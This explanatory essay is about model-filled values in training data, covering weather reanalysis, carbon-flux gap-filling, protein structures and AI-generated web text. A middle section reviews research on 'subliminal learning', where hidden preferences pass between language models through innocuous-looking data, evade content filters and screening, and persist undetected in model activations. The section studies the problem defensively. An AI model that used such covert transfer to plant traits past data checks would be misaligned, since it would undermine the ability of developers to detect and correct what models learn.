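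Here the error enters only through the input, unlike in weather forecasting, where both the input and the target contain infill. The predicted protein shapes are infill, but the amino-acid sequences the network learns to predict are real. The network can still learn to rely on a clue in the predicted shapes and then fail when that clue is missing.

The repair step supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues trained another network to restore experimental structures in which they had displaced a few backbone atoms, then ran the AlphaFold predictions through it. This recovered 55% to 68% of the lost accuracy, depending on the inverse-folding network. The average distance from the experimental structures hardly changed, so the harm came mainly from local details that barely affect this average.

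Predicted structures have also been useful. ESM-IF, an inverse-folding network trained on millions of them, performs well, and AlphaFold 3 reportedly used AlphaFold 2 predictions together with experimental data. The experiment by Tan and colleagues doesn't contradict these results, because it replaced each protein's experimental structure with a prediction for the same protein. The networks therefore received the errors of infill without its main benefit, coverage of proteins nobody has studied in the laboratory.

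### Carbon fluxes and northern sunlight

Towers above forests, bogs and fields use a technique called eddy covariance to measure how much carbon dioxide passes between the ecosystem and the air. Instruments record the wind and the gas concentration 10 to 20 times a second, and software converts the readings into a net flux for each half-hour. In FLUXNET2015, a global collection of tower records, 68% of the half-hours are missing on average, according to *A widely-used eddy covariance gap-filling method creates systematic bias* (Vekuri, Tuovinen and colleagues, 2023). Some instruments fail, but most gaps arise because scientists discard readings from conditions in which the technique doesn't work, particularly at night.

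The standard filling method, marginal distribution sampling (MDS), replaces a missing flux with the average of fluxes the same tower measured under similar sunlight, temperature and air dryness. This goes wrong where dim half-hours far outnumber bright ones, as they do in the north. Suppose sunlight was 300 watts per square metre during a gap, and MDS uses readings taken between 250 and 350. If 60% of them come from the dimmer half of this range, averaging 275, and 40% from the brighter half, averaging 325, the average sunlight across all the readings is 295. The filled value then reflects photosynthesis in slightly dimmer light than there was during the gap. The error is small, but it tends to have the same sign in every daytime gap, so it builds up over the year.

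Vekuri and colleagues first hid measured values in 882 yearly records and found a clear daytime bias north of about 50 degrees. They then created complete synthetic records for ten sites in Finland and Sweden and removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the values in realistic patterns. When they compared the filled yearly totals with the true ones, MDS had overestimated emission or underestimated uptake in 29 of 30 cases. With 70% missing, the typical error at a site was 3 to 17 grams of carbon per square metre per year, and the largest error in any test was 42 grams. Northern ecosystems absorb about 17 grams on average, so the error can be as large as the uptake itself.

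At 30% missing, the typical error was 2 to 10 grams. If the fill error c were constant, the bias f·c would more than double between 30% and 70% missing, but it grew less than that. One likely reason is that MDS has a small error in the opposite direction at night, which offsets part of the daytime error when many night values are missing. Averaging the dim and bright readings separately and then averaging the two results reduced the bias. In the example above, this gives exactly 300 watts. XGBoost, a machine-learning method based on decision trees, did better still, with typical errors between −4 and 2 grams.

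An earlier comparison of 15 filling methods found only a modest effect on yearly totals, but it was limited to forests within a 20-degree band of latitude.

### Do flux maps learn from the filled values?

Each tower covers a small area, so researchers train models on tower records to estimate fluxes elsewhere. Nelson, Walther and colleagues (2024) trained XGBoost on data from 294 towers to make the hourly global maps in *X-BASE*. They kept an hour if at least one of its half-hours was measured or "gap-filled with confidence", so the training data include some infill. This rule probably doesn't exclude the northern bias, because Vekuri and colleagues found it in gaps of three days or less, which are comparatively easy to fill.

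Nelson and colleagues expect gap-filling errors to affect global maps. If the maps underestimated carbon uptake by 10 grams per square metre a year across the 20.6 million square kilometres of northern ecosystems, they would miss about 0.2 billion tonnes a year, more than half of what those ecosystems absorb. The real effect is probably smaller, because the measured hours in the training data include the correct response to sunlight. Other errors also seem to matter more globally. MDS makes carbon uptake look too small, yet X-BASE's estimate of global uptake for 2015 to 2020, 5.6 billion tonnes a year, is higher than two estimates based on atmospheric carbon dioxide, which are 4.1 and 3.5 billion.

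X-BASE also contains other infill. The towers don't directly measure two of the four mapped fluxes, total photosynthesis and water loss from plants, so statistical methods derive them from other readings. The model uses weather data from ERA5 to extend the tower results to the rest of the world. An error in ERA5's temperature or sunlight can therefore change the carbon map even if every tower record is correct.

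Some researchers include filled values on purpose. *Evaluating modeling approaches for estimating net ecosystem exchange in Canadian peatlands* uses 21 sites where 15% to 77% of the half-hours were missing and MDS filled the gaps. The paper argues that too little data would remain without infill, and that the models should reproduce the estimates standard practice would give at a site. This is reasonable if the aim is consistency with existing records, but it makes any bias in standard practice part of the target. As a compromise, *CarbonBench* (2026), a set of tests for flux models, weights training values by their quality, partly because of gap-filling.

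### How much of the web is generated?

The sources of a web crawl change over time, as those of a weather record do. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

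These figures cover all pages in a snapshot, including old ones, and the share of generated text among new pages can follow a different trend. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the firm Graphite, which found that the share among new English-language articles rose steeply and then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The two results are compatible, since the overall share keeps rising as long as generated text is more common in new pages than in existing ones.

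The share also varies by language and type of site. In August 2026 it was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages without English, and 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov sites. A separate study cited by Visokay and colleagues found AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025.

The estimates depend on detectors that make many mistakes. Visokay and colleagues used a classifier trained on labelled examples to check every page. They also ran a tool that measures how predictable a text is, but only on pages containing English. They assumed that almost nothing written before 2022 was machine-generated, so they counted any flag on an older page as a false alarm. The classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, although they had set it to flag 1% of human text in benchmark tests. A commercial detector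 flagged only 2 of 20,100 older pages, but it was too expensive to run on the full sample.

If a detector catches a share s of generated pages and wrongly flags a share a of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − a) / (s − a).

If 20% of mixed-language pages were generated and the classifier caught 72% of those, roughly its rate in English tests, it would flag 37% of all mixed-language pages, and about six in ten flags would be wrong. Visokay and colleagues correct for such errors with a more detailed version of this formula, in which the rates can vary with language, length and type of site.

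The correction is least certain for languages other than English. In tests, the classifier caught only 36% of generated non-English text, and the test texts came from models of around 2023. If it catches 50% on today's web, the generated share of non-English pages would be about 12% instead of 17%. The overall estimate would then fall by almost two points, which is more than the 1.5-point width of the stated 95% range (22.9% to 24.4%). Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. For example, the model treats a page that both detectors miss as strong evidence of human writing, but the detectors tend to miss the same generated pages.

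An approximate share is enough to show how a false trend can arise. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million words and language models use it 100 times. If generated text grows from nothing to 24% of the words in a crawl, the word's frequency rises to about 32 per million, even though people's writing hasn't changed. The size of the false trend would differ between .com and .gov sites, much as new snow observations changed ERA5 more in some countries than in others. However, the share of pages isn't the same as the share of words, and many of the pages contain human text that AI only edited.

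### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated text can also pass on a specific preference to the model that learns from it, even when the text never mentions that preference. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning when they published the original experiment in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same base model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

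A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared base matters. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, and let g be the gradient of the model's output for some input, meaning how the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about g·Δ. A student that starts from the base and takes a small training step to reduce this difference moves its weights by η(g·Δ)g, where η is the step size. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

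η(g·Δ)²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whether the input is about cats or numbers. If the student started from other weights, its own gradient g′ would replace one of the two factors, and the product (g·Δ)(g′·Δ) could have either sign.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to share. They used small language models, mostly from the Pythia family, and measured the probability that a student named the teacher's favourite animal. The second column shows how often this probability was higher for a student than for every control student. The control students had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 5%.

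| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared base, but it is then usually small. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary filtered text, which can carry more information than numbers.

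### Why content filters miss the signal

A content filter checks whether each item mentions the trait, but the signal can lie in how often the teacher produces each of several harmless alternatives. If an unbiased model writes a certain number in 1% of positions and the teacher with the cat preference writes it in 1.2%, no single list reveals the difference, and deleting lists that contain the number would also remove most of its legitimate uses.

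To test the role of these frequencies, Tang and colleagues took lists from an unbiased model and replaced each number with a random draw from the teacher's number frequencies, so the order carried no information. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments had suggested that the exact sequence mattered more. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. Other work, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), traced the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the training loss removed most of the transfer.

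Checking the meaning of the text doesn't help much either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins faithfully paraphrased sentences that called them vicious bullies. Student models trained on the paraphrases still picked up the preference, about as strongly as from unrelated text. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, report that no tested method of screening the data reliably finds or removes a bias, even when the defender knows what to look for.

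### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50% of answers with a medium-sized add-on but only about 10% with the largest. Removing the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation, lowered the 50% figure to 13%. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

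Tang and colleagues later found transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact goes too far. But its size does depend heavily on the training method and on how researchers test for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that most studies can't show whether a student has learned to like an animal or merely to think of it more often, because their teachers always favour that animal.

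The trait can also survive several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started with three owl-loving teachers and trained ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model and learned only from the previous generation's numbers. Owls appeared in all of the teachers' answers, 55.6% of the first students' and 21.1% of the tenth generation's, but in none of the base model's 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value each generation, so this loop weakened the bias instead of amplifying it. The figures may not be typical, since two of the three teachers were chosen for how much of their output passed the filter.

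Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although their internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding the shift from such a student to the untreated base model made the base model mention owls, even without the prompt. Testing only a model's answers can therefore miss a trait that is still present in the model.

These experiments are most relevant to developers who train a model on output from a closely related model, such as an earlier version built on the same base model. A web crawl mixes human writing with text from many unrelated models, so any one model's hidden preferences should have much less influence. That influence could grow if a single model family generated a large part of the text.

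### What ties infill to the world

The filled values in ERA5, flux records and protein databases are conditional infill, while most generated web pages are closer to free samples. Pages that AI only edited fall between the two, but the 24% estimate doesn't count them separately.

A new weather station reduces both the filled fraction f and the fill error c, because its measurements correct the infill around it. But adding a human-written page to a crawl reduces only the generated share, without correcting any of the errors on the generated pages.

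## Why ordinary tests miss these artifacts, and which tests find them

Measurements can show where infill is wrong and can also correct it. But researchers usually score AI weather models against an analysis or reanalysis, because these have a value for every grid point. If the forecast and the analysis contain the same error, subtracting one from the other cancels it, so this circular evaluation makes the forecast look better than it is.

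### When errors cancel

Suppose that the forecast has an error with variance σf² and the analysis has one with variance σa², and that both errors are zero on average. The measured squared error is then

σf² + σa² − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is the correlation between the two errors multiplied by their standard deviations. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the measured squared error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, while the true squared error is 1. With no correlation, the measured squared error would be 2, so a flawed reference can also make a forecast look worse than it is.

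Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival forecast has a true squared error of only 0.8, and its errors are independent of those in the analysis. Scored against the analysis, it gets 1.8, more than four times the score of the worse forecast. Against thermometers with independent errors of variance 1.5, the worse forecast scores 2.5 and the rival 2.3. This ranking is correct, although the relative gap looks smaller than it is.

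*On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) warns about this correlation mainly for forecasts a few hours ahead, which still resemble the analysis they started from. A network trained on ERA5 can also carry a bias it learned in training into forecasts of any length.

Scoring against a different analysis doesn't necessarily help. *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) recommends comparing each system with its own analysis, so that every forecast starts with zero error, but this can go wrong. *HealDA* describes a network of the same name that turns satellite and other observations directly into an analysis, from which other models can start their forecasts. The network's humidity maps are smoother than ERA5's, and scoring humidity forecasts against them instead of ERA5 made every system look 12 to 24 hours better, even ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which does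 not use HealDA. In the extreme case, a forecast that always gave the long-term average would score perfectly against a reference that did the same.

*HealDA* therefore recommends comparing all systems against one fixed reference that was not produced by machine learning. This makes the comparison consistent but doesn't remove shared errors. Shared errors also mean that the difference between ERA5 and ECMWF's closely related operational analysis probably understates ERA5's true error.

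### Scores against weather stations

*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) scored seven AI models over India against 458 weather stations, rain gauges and satellite images. In 2022, errors in surface temperature and wind were 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, the two errors differed by a factor of about two.

These percentages don't measure circularity alone. An error that is 15% to 45% larger corresponds to a squared error 1.3 to 2.1 times as large, and station errors could add that much even if the forecasts and ERA5 had no errors in common. Comparing the forecasts with two gridded references gives better evidence of circularity. Most of the networks had their lowest errors against ERA5, their main training data. Aurora, a Microsoft network trained on a wider mix of data, had its lowest errors against ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts.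 So did GraphCast beyond one day ahead, probably because its developers had fine-tuned this version on ECMWF's high-resolution data. The networks thus tended to score best against data similar to their training data, which station errors can't explain.

No model was best for every variable at the stations. Aurora and ECMWF's AIFS did best for temperature, AIFS for north–south wind, and GraphCast and the much older FourCastNet for east–west wind. On a July day that Gupta and colleagues mapped against ERA5, Aurora had some of the larger regional temperature errors. This suggests that the ranking depends on the reference data, but a single day is weak evidence against a year of station scores. The ranking for rain also changed between years. GraphCast had lower errors than AIFS at most lead times in 2022, but AIFS did better beyond the first day in 2024. Both models' rainfall forecasts correlated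 more strongly with ERA5 than with the gauges.

In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of monsoon onset, the date when steady rain begins, which matters to farmers deciding when to plant. When they used rain gauges to judge forecasts for central India up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were about two days smaller than the error from using the historical average date. When they defined onset by ERA5's large-scale winds instead, the advantage grew to three or four days. They note that such winds may be easier to predict than local rain, but also that most of the networks had trained on ERA5's winds. Testing against a wind record independent of ERA5 would help to separate the two explanations.

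An earlier study, *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024), found less cause for concern. It collected 2023 readings from nearly 13,000 stations worldwide. Against these readings, Aurora's typical temperature error was 2.42 K, compared with 2.77 K for ECMWF's physics-based forecast. Aurora's lead was much the same as in earlier tests against ERA5, so circular scoring had not created it. In southeastern Europe in July 2023, however, Aurora's advantage in early-afternoon temperature almost vanished for forecasts up to two days ahead. During a heatwave that month, Aurora, the physics-based forecast and ERA5 all had a similar pattern of errors, much of which a score against ERA5 would have hidden.

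*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts against station readings, storm reports and cyclone tracks where possible, and against ERA5 otherwise. For the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, AIFS was the only AI model to beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast of the peak temperature at every lead time, and no AI model beat its forecast of the overnight low at every lead time. The benchmark still scores atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, against ERA5, so that part remains circular.

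The same problem affects tests of methods meant to improve on ERA5. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* points out that earlier studies often discarded observations that disagreed with ERA5 or scored their results against it. These designs can't show whether a method corrects ERA5's biases. The benchmark withholds about 15% of 11,849 American stations from each method and tests on those. At those stations, the best generative method reduced ERA5's typical error by 35.7%, and a classical method reduced it by 33.3%.

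Tests need to include stations hidden from the method. Without ERA5 as its background, the classical method improved on ERA5 by 65% at the stations it used but by only 13% at the hidden ones. The generative methods learned from ERA5 what weather maps look like, and the researchers acknowledge that these methods inherit its systematic biases.

### What stations get wrong

Weather stations have biases too. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024) describes a wind bias from third-party stations with anemometers at non-standard heights. Their readings had contaminated the grid that forecasters used to calibrate automated forecasts. Over short grass, wind at 2 metres is roughly a quarter weaker than at the standard 10 metres, and averaging over more days doesn't remove this error. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023)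 also notes that stations are unevenly spread and that a single station's record can contain breaks.

A correct station reading can also differ from a correct grid-cell average. On 26 July 2023, a station on the Greek island of Skyros recorded 44.0 °C, while the ERA5 value was 31.6 °C. Jin and colleagues attribute such differences to the region's many islands, which heat up much faster than the surrounding sea. The ERA5 value may be a reasonable average for a cell that is mostly water but a poor estimate of the temperature on the island.

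This makes some gaps between scores hard to interpret. *AICON* (2026) compares the German weather service's network with ICON, the service's physics-based model. The network's advantage is much larger when forecasts are scored against the ICON analysis than against stations and weather balloons. *AICON* attributes this difference to interpolation, because the network has far fewer vertical levels and loses more accuracy when its output is converted to the heights of the observations. Errors that the network shares with the analysis would have the same effect. Interpolating ICON from the same few levels would show how much of the difference comes from interpolation.

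Quality control can make a test depend on ERA5 even when the test was meant to avoid it. When a station's readings fall into separate groups, the procedure in *WeatherReal* treats the group closest to ERA5 as normal, even if it is the smallest. This is sensible if a sensor breaks, but it can discard good readings where ERA5 is wrong. As Typhoon Talim reached China in July 2023, one station's pressure fell about 10 hPa below ERA5's value and failed the check. Jin and colleagues restored the reading with a special rule for low-pressure centres.

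Station scores are least informative where stations are sparse, which is where infill matters most. ERA5 often agrees better with stations in densely observed regions, and those regions contribute most of the stations in an average. The American benchmark partly addresses this by grouping hidden stations by their distance from the stations in use. The generative methods' improvement fell from about 40% within 10 km to about 25% at 50 to 60 km. There were no observations over the Great Lakes to check the results against.

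### Looking for a step

Even a fair score averages over many places and dates, so it rarely shows where or when an artifact occurs. A breakpoint test looks for the date at which the average of a series changes. It works best on the difference between two records of the same place, because the real weather affects both records and mostly cancels out. Here are ten made-up years of average temperature in °C.

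| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | 9.1 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Station | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The reanalysis alone looks unremarkable, with an average of 9.05 in the first six years and 8.95 in the last four. The test for a break in the difference series covers every possible date. For each date, it adds up the squared distances of the yearly differences from their averages before and after the break. The sum is 0.88 without a break, 0.39 with a break after year 5, 0.15 after year 6 and 0.46 after year 7. Every other date gives a much larger sum than year 6, after which the average difference drops from 1.00 to 0.45.

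The remaining scatter has a standard deviation of √(0.15/8) = 0.14, so the standard error of the step is 0.14 × √(1/6 + 1/4) = 0.09. The step of 0.55 is about six times its standard error. If the date had been known in advance, a ratio of 2.3 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing the best of nine dates makes a large step more likely to arise by chance, so a cautious threshold is about 3.8. In this example the station warmed by 0.45 °C between the two periods, and the false cooling hid all of it.

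The test doesn't show which record changed, since the step may have appeared because someone moved the station. Comparing both records with a third often settles this. If the reanalysis uses the station's readings, part of any station fault also enters the reanalysis. With a gain of 0.5, a jump of 1 °C in the thermometer would appear as a step of only 0.5 °C in the difference. A slow drift is harder to find than a step, and the test can't detect a step that both records share.

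Gridded observations can also contain such steps. Masiwal and colleagues cite evidence that changes in which stations were available caused a false jump in extreme rainfall in Indian gauge maps around the mid-1970s. They used a coarser data set with a fixed network of 1,380 stations to avoid it.

### Withholding an instrument

A breakpoint shows when a record changed, but not why. If a new satellite started sending data at that time, a reanalysis centre can repeat the assimilation without its data. If the step disappears, the satellite's data caused it. This test requires the full assimilation system and a lot of computing. ERA5's system completes six to nine days of weather per day, according to *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations*, so repeating one year takes about 40 to 60 days. ECMWF used low resolution when it ran tests that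 left out aircraft data and most satellite data.

The result depends on which other instruments remain. In the simple calculation for a drifting model, satellites that raised the gain from 0.1 to 0.5 cooled the analysis by 0.8 K. Removing the same satellites from a modern network with a gain of 0.8 would lower the gain only to about 0.76 and warm the analysis by less than 0.01 K. A test on recent years could therefore show almost no effect from an instrument that caused a large step decades ago. Determining which of the two runs is closer to the truth also requires measurements that neither run used.

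Missing data sometimes provide a natural experiment. During 2022, the archive that supplied HealDA's observations had gaps in its satellite microwave data, some lasting a month. Most of the network's errors against ERA5 rose by only 5% to 10%. HealDA makes each analysis from a single day of observations, so missing data affect it immediately. A reanalysis also carries information from earlier observations in its background, so an experiment that withholds data has to run long enough for that information to fade.

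### Years inside and outside training

A network that has memorised dates in its training data should do worse in years outside that data. Testing on such years exposed the emulator that reproduced the stratospheric wind cycle only up to the end of its training period. The test needs trustworthy observations from outside the training period. India's rain gauges go back to 1901, so Masiwal and colleagues could test networks on 1965 to 1978 as well as on recent years. Their conclusions changed little with the period, except for FuXi-S2S, which did better in a period that overlapped its training data. But only three later years were available for that network, so chance may explain the difference.

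The years can also differ in difficulty. Most models appeared more skilful when the test included the earlier years, mainly because the baseline they were measured against, the historical average date, was about a day less accurate. The forecasts for those years also started from ERA5 analyses made with far less satellite data. Running a physics-based model on the same years would help separate these effects from memorisation.

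This test misses any error present throughout the record, such as a constant bias. The test is also becoming harder to run because some recent networks train on the entire ERA5 archive. McGovern and colleagues ask developers to keep 2020 to 2024 out of training.

### Short forecasts and ensemble spread

Mapping where a network's short forecasts differ from ERA5 requires only the trained network and the reanalysis. The map can reveal intermittent errors, such as the false warm spells over Ethiopia. Christensen and colleagues recommend this test particularly where the original background forecasts are unavailable. It doesn't reveal constant errors, because the network has learned to reproduce them.

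Comparing forecasts with later measurements can reveal some constant errors. *HealDA* reports six-hour forecasts started from ERA5 and from HealDA's analyses, checked against readings that neither analysis had used. The forecasts started from ERA5 were slightly more accurate for every variable. This test still misses a bias in the instruments, since the same bias may have entered the analysis hours earlier.

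The spread of an ensemble can be checked in a similar way. If it correctly describes the error of the analysis, then independent measurements should differ from the analysis by an average squared amount of

spread² + measurement error².

If the ensemble spread is 0.5 K and the thermometer error is 0.6 K, the typical difference should be 0.78 K. If it is actually 1.2 K, the spread misses another error of about 0.9 K. Some of that error may come from comparing a point with a grid cell. This check is impossible where there are no measurements, and a small spread there may only mean that all ensemble members share the same bias.

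Two figures in *HealDA* allow a rough check of ERA5's spread against its error. At 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the spread of ERA5's temperatures is 0.34 K, but ERA5 differs from the starting state of ECMWF's operational ensemble by 0.71 K. If the two had independent errors of equal size, each error would be 0.5 K, and shared errors would make the true error larger. The figures come from different years and grids, but they agree with ECMWF's warning that the spread is too small.

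### Training with and without the filled values

Researchers can find out what a network learned from infill by training it twice, once with the filled values and once without. The protein experiment was an unusually clean example because every predicted structure had an experimental counterpart. Most filled values have no such counterpart, so the second network has to learn from less data. Training a third network with the same number of values removed at random would show how much the smaller data set matters. Researchers also need to know which values are infill. This is a problem for web text because detectors make many mistakes.

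Random variation between training runs can hide the effect, as it may have done when Tao and colleagues retrained their network on ERA5.1. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs that differ only in their random start. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, and averaging eight runs of each version reduces this to half a point.

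HealDA's developers made a comparison of this kind after discovering that some temperature and humidity values listed with their radio occultation observations were a model's background, interpolated to the measurement location. They fine-tuned a version of the network without these values, and its error against ERA5 rose by about 6% for the height of the 500 hPa surface and 4% for temperature at 850 hPa.

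The larger error doesn't prove that the infill was useful, because the new version also lost the satellite winds, which contain real information. The background values may also have led HealDA to reproduce errors that ERA5 shares, which would improve its score against ERA5. Scoring both versions against independent measurements could settle whether this happened. If the version with infill did better against ERA5 but worse against the measurements, it would have learned an artifact.

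## Ways to train with less harm from infill

Developers can limit what a network learns from infill while keeping the coverage it provides. The smallest change is to record which values a model supplied, and the largest is to train only on observations. For free samples such as generated text, the main protection is to keep the real data from one generation of models to the next, and filtering can provide more. The remedies below mostly suit conditional infill, because some observations exist to check or replace the filled values.

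### Keep a record of what a model supplied

A mask is a map that marks which cells are infill. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*, used masks when they extended ECMWF's forecasting network to the sea surface, waves and sea ice. The network can't process blanks, so they rescaled the data and put a zero in every land cell. They left those cells out of the loss and used the mask to blank them in the forecast, so users can't mistake the fill for a prediction.

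In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) marked missing inputs differently for Google's September 2026 forecasting network, replacing the satellite images missing from early training years with each channel's average value. A network can easily recognise a completely uniform image as missing, but an average value in a single cell could also be a real reading, so scattered gaps need a separate mask.

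A yes-or-no mask doesn't suit a reanalysis, where observations influence most values to some degree. The gain K would be more informative, and users could calculate it from two ensemble spreads. With the best gain, the error variance of the analysis is (1 − K)σb², so

K = 1 − σa²/σb²,

where σa and σb are the typical errors of the analysis and the background. If the spread falls from 0.5 K in the background to 0.4 K in the analysis, the gain is 0.36. If it doesn't fall at all, the value comes from the model. Storing both spreads in full would triple the size of the data set. At half the resolution and every three hours, as ECMWF now stores ERA5's spread, each would add only about a twelfth.

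In their essay on data curation, Abel and colleagues recommend a measure that takes fewer resources, which is to classify variables by how much observations constrain them. The NCEP/NCAR reanalysis, an American record from the 1990s, did this with letters. Class A was for variables that observations strongly constrain, such as upper-air temperature and wind. Class B was for those that the model also strongly influences, such as humidity, and class C for those that come from the model alone, such as rainfall. The letters take almost no storage, but each one covers a variable everywhere and at all dates, so it can't show that observations constrained Antarctic temperatures much better after 1979 than before. Abel and colleagues also ask producers to document the uncertainty of each variable.

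A provenance record lists the data and models behind a product. It matters more as the chains of products built from other products get longer. ORAS6, the ocean reanalysis that Hahner and colleagues used for training, is driven by ERA5's weather, and so is their wave data set. According to Hersbach and colleagues, ORAS6 also supplies the initial ocean state for ERA6. An error in ERA5's winds could therefore reach ERA6 through ORAS6, even though ERA6 uses a newer weather model. *Reconstructing Carbon Monoxide Reanalysis with Machine Learning* suggests using its network to extend a record of atmospheric composition back to years without satellite measurements. Those years would need a label to distinguish them from the rest.

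These records make other remedies possible, because developers can't leave out or down-weight infill unless they know where it is. The records don't remove any errors themselves.

### Leave infill out of the loss

If the loss counts only cells with observations, training no longer pushes the network to reproduce infill. The network still outputs a value for every cell, but its values in regions without observations are based on what it learned elsewhere.

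Training a model only on real observations can leave it biased where observations are sparse, as Rasp and colleagues found with WeatherNext 3. One part of the model predicts temperature and humidity near the ground at any location, but its loss covers only places and hours with reports. In 2024 it could draw on about 5,000 airport stations, 15,000 other stations, mostly in Europe and North America, and 3,000 ship and buoy readings an hour. Its forecasts had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas.

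Rasp and colleagues' solution was to put some infill back. For every hour, they picked 2,000 random locations and treated values from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational forecasts as station readings. If all the real stations reported every hour, these "pseudo-stations" would make up about 8% of the training values, but in an empty region they would make up nearly all of them. The biases became much smaller, and forecasts for stations hidden from training didn't get worse. With so few stations in these regions, the team presumably judged the biases largely against gridded analyses, so part of the improvement may just be closer agreement with ECMWF's model.

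### Give uncertain values less weight

A less drastic change is to divide each squared error in the loss by the variance of the analysis, so that uncertain values count less. Suppose half of the targets for similar weather come from well-observed years, with a standard deviation of 0.3 K and no bias. The other half come from poorly observed years, with a standard deviation of 0.6 K and a warm bias of 1 K. Training with an unweighted loss makes the forecast 0.5 K too warm. Dividing by the variance gives the better values four times as much weight, which reduces the bias to 0.2 K.

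The remaining bias is this large because the spread doesn't include the shared error of 1 K. The true squared error of the poorer values is 0.6² + 1² = 1.36, about fifteen times that of the better ones. Weights based on the true squared error would reduce the bias to 0.06 K. A spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere would do no harm here, because only the ratio of the weights matters. The harm occurs where all members share a bias, because the weights there are too high.

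Weighting also doesn't help where every value is equally uncertain. If a region never had observations, all its targets get the same low weight, and a network that can identify the region still learns their average. The method mainly helps where the same place has both good and poor values, for instance because coverage improved over time. It can also worsen forecasts for poorly observed regions, because errors there count less in training.

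Brajard and colleagues used weights of this kind in their toy atmosphere, but large weather networks usually weight the loss by variable and height. WeatherNext 3 comes close to weighting by quality for rain. Hourly rainfall from ECMWF's model, which observations constrain least, has a weight of 0.05, while a satellite-based estimate has a weight of 0.75. Rasp and colleagues don't explain these particular weights.

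The information needed for finer weights often exists already. ORAS6, for example, has ten ensemble members besides its main version, but Hahner and colleagues leave their use to future work. Developers could also draw a different member at random in each training step, much as multiple imputation uses several completed data sets. Training would then reflect some of the uncertainty, but not the errors that all members share.

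### Choose the years

ECMWF trains its recent networks in two stages. The marine version of AIFS first learned six-hour forecasts from 1993–2022 data, then forecasts of up to 72 hours from 2016–2022 data. Hahner and colleagues chose recent years for the second stage because they match the current climate and have denser and better observations. The first stage used data starting in 1993 instead of 1979 only because ORAS6 doesn't yet go back further, and losing those fourteen years had a negligible effect on forecast accuracy.

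The order of the stages has some theoretical support. In Li and Zou's regression model, the bias from a flawed data source disappears if training starts with that source and continues with enough good data. In ERA5, however, the later years are still partly infill, so training on them last removes only errors that had faded by then, such as the excess snow of the 1950s.

Some errors are also more common in recent years. The false warm spells over Ethiopia, for example, were much rarer in 2000 than in 2014 to 2016, so fine-tuning on 2016 to 2022 might make this error worse.

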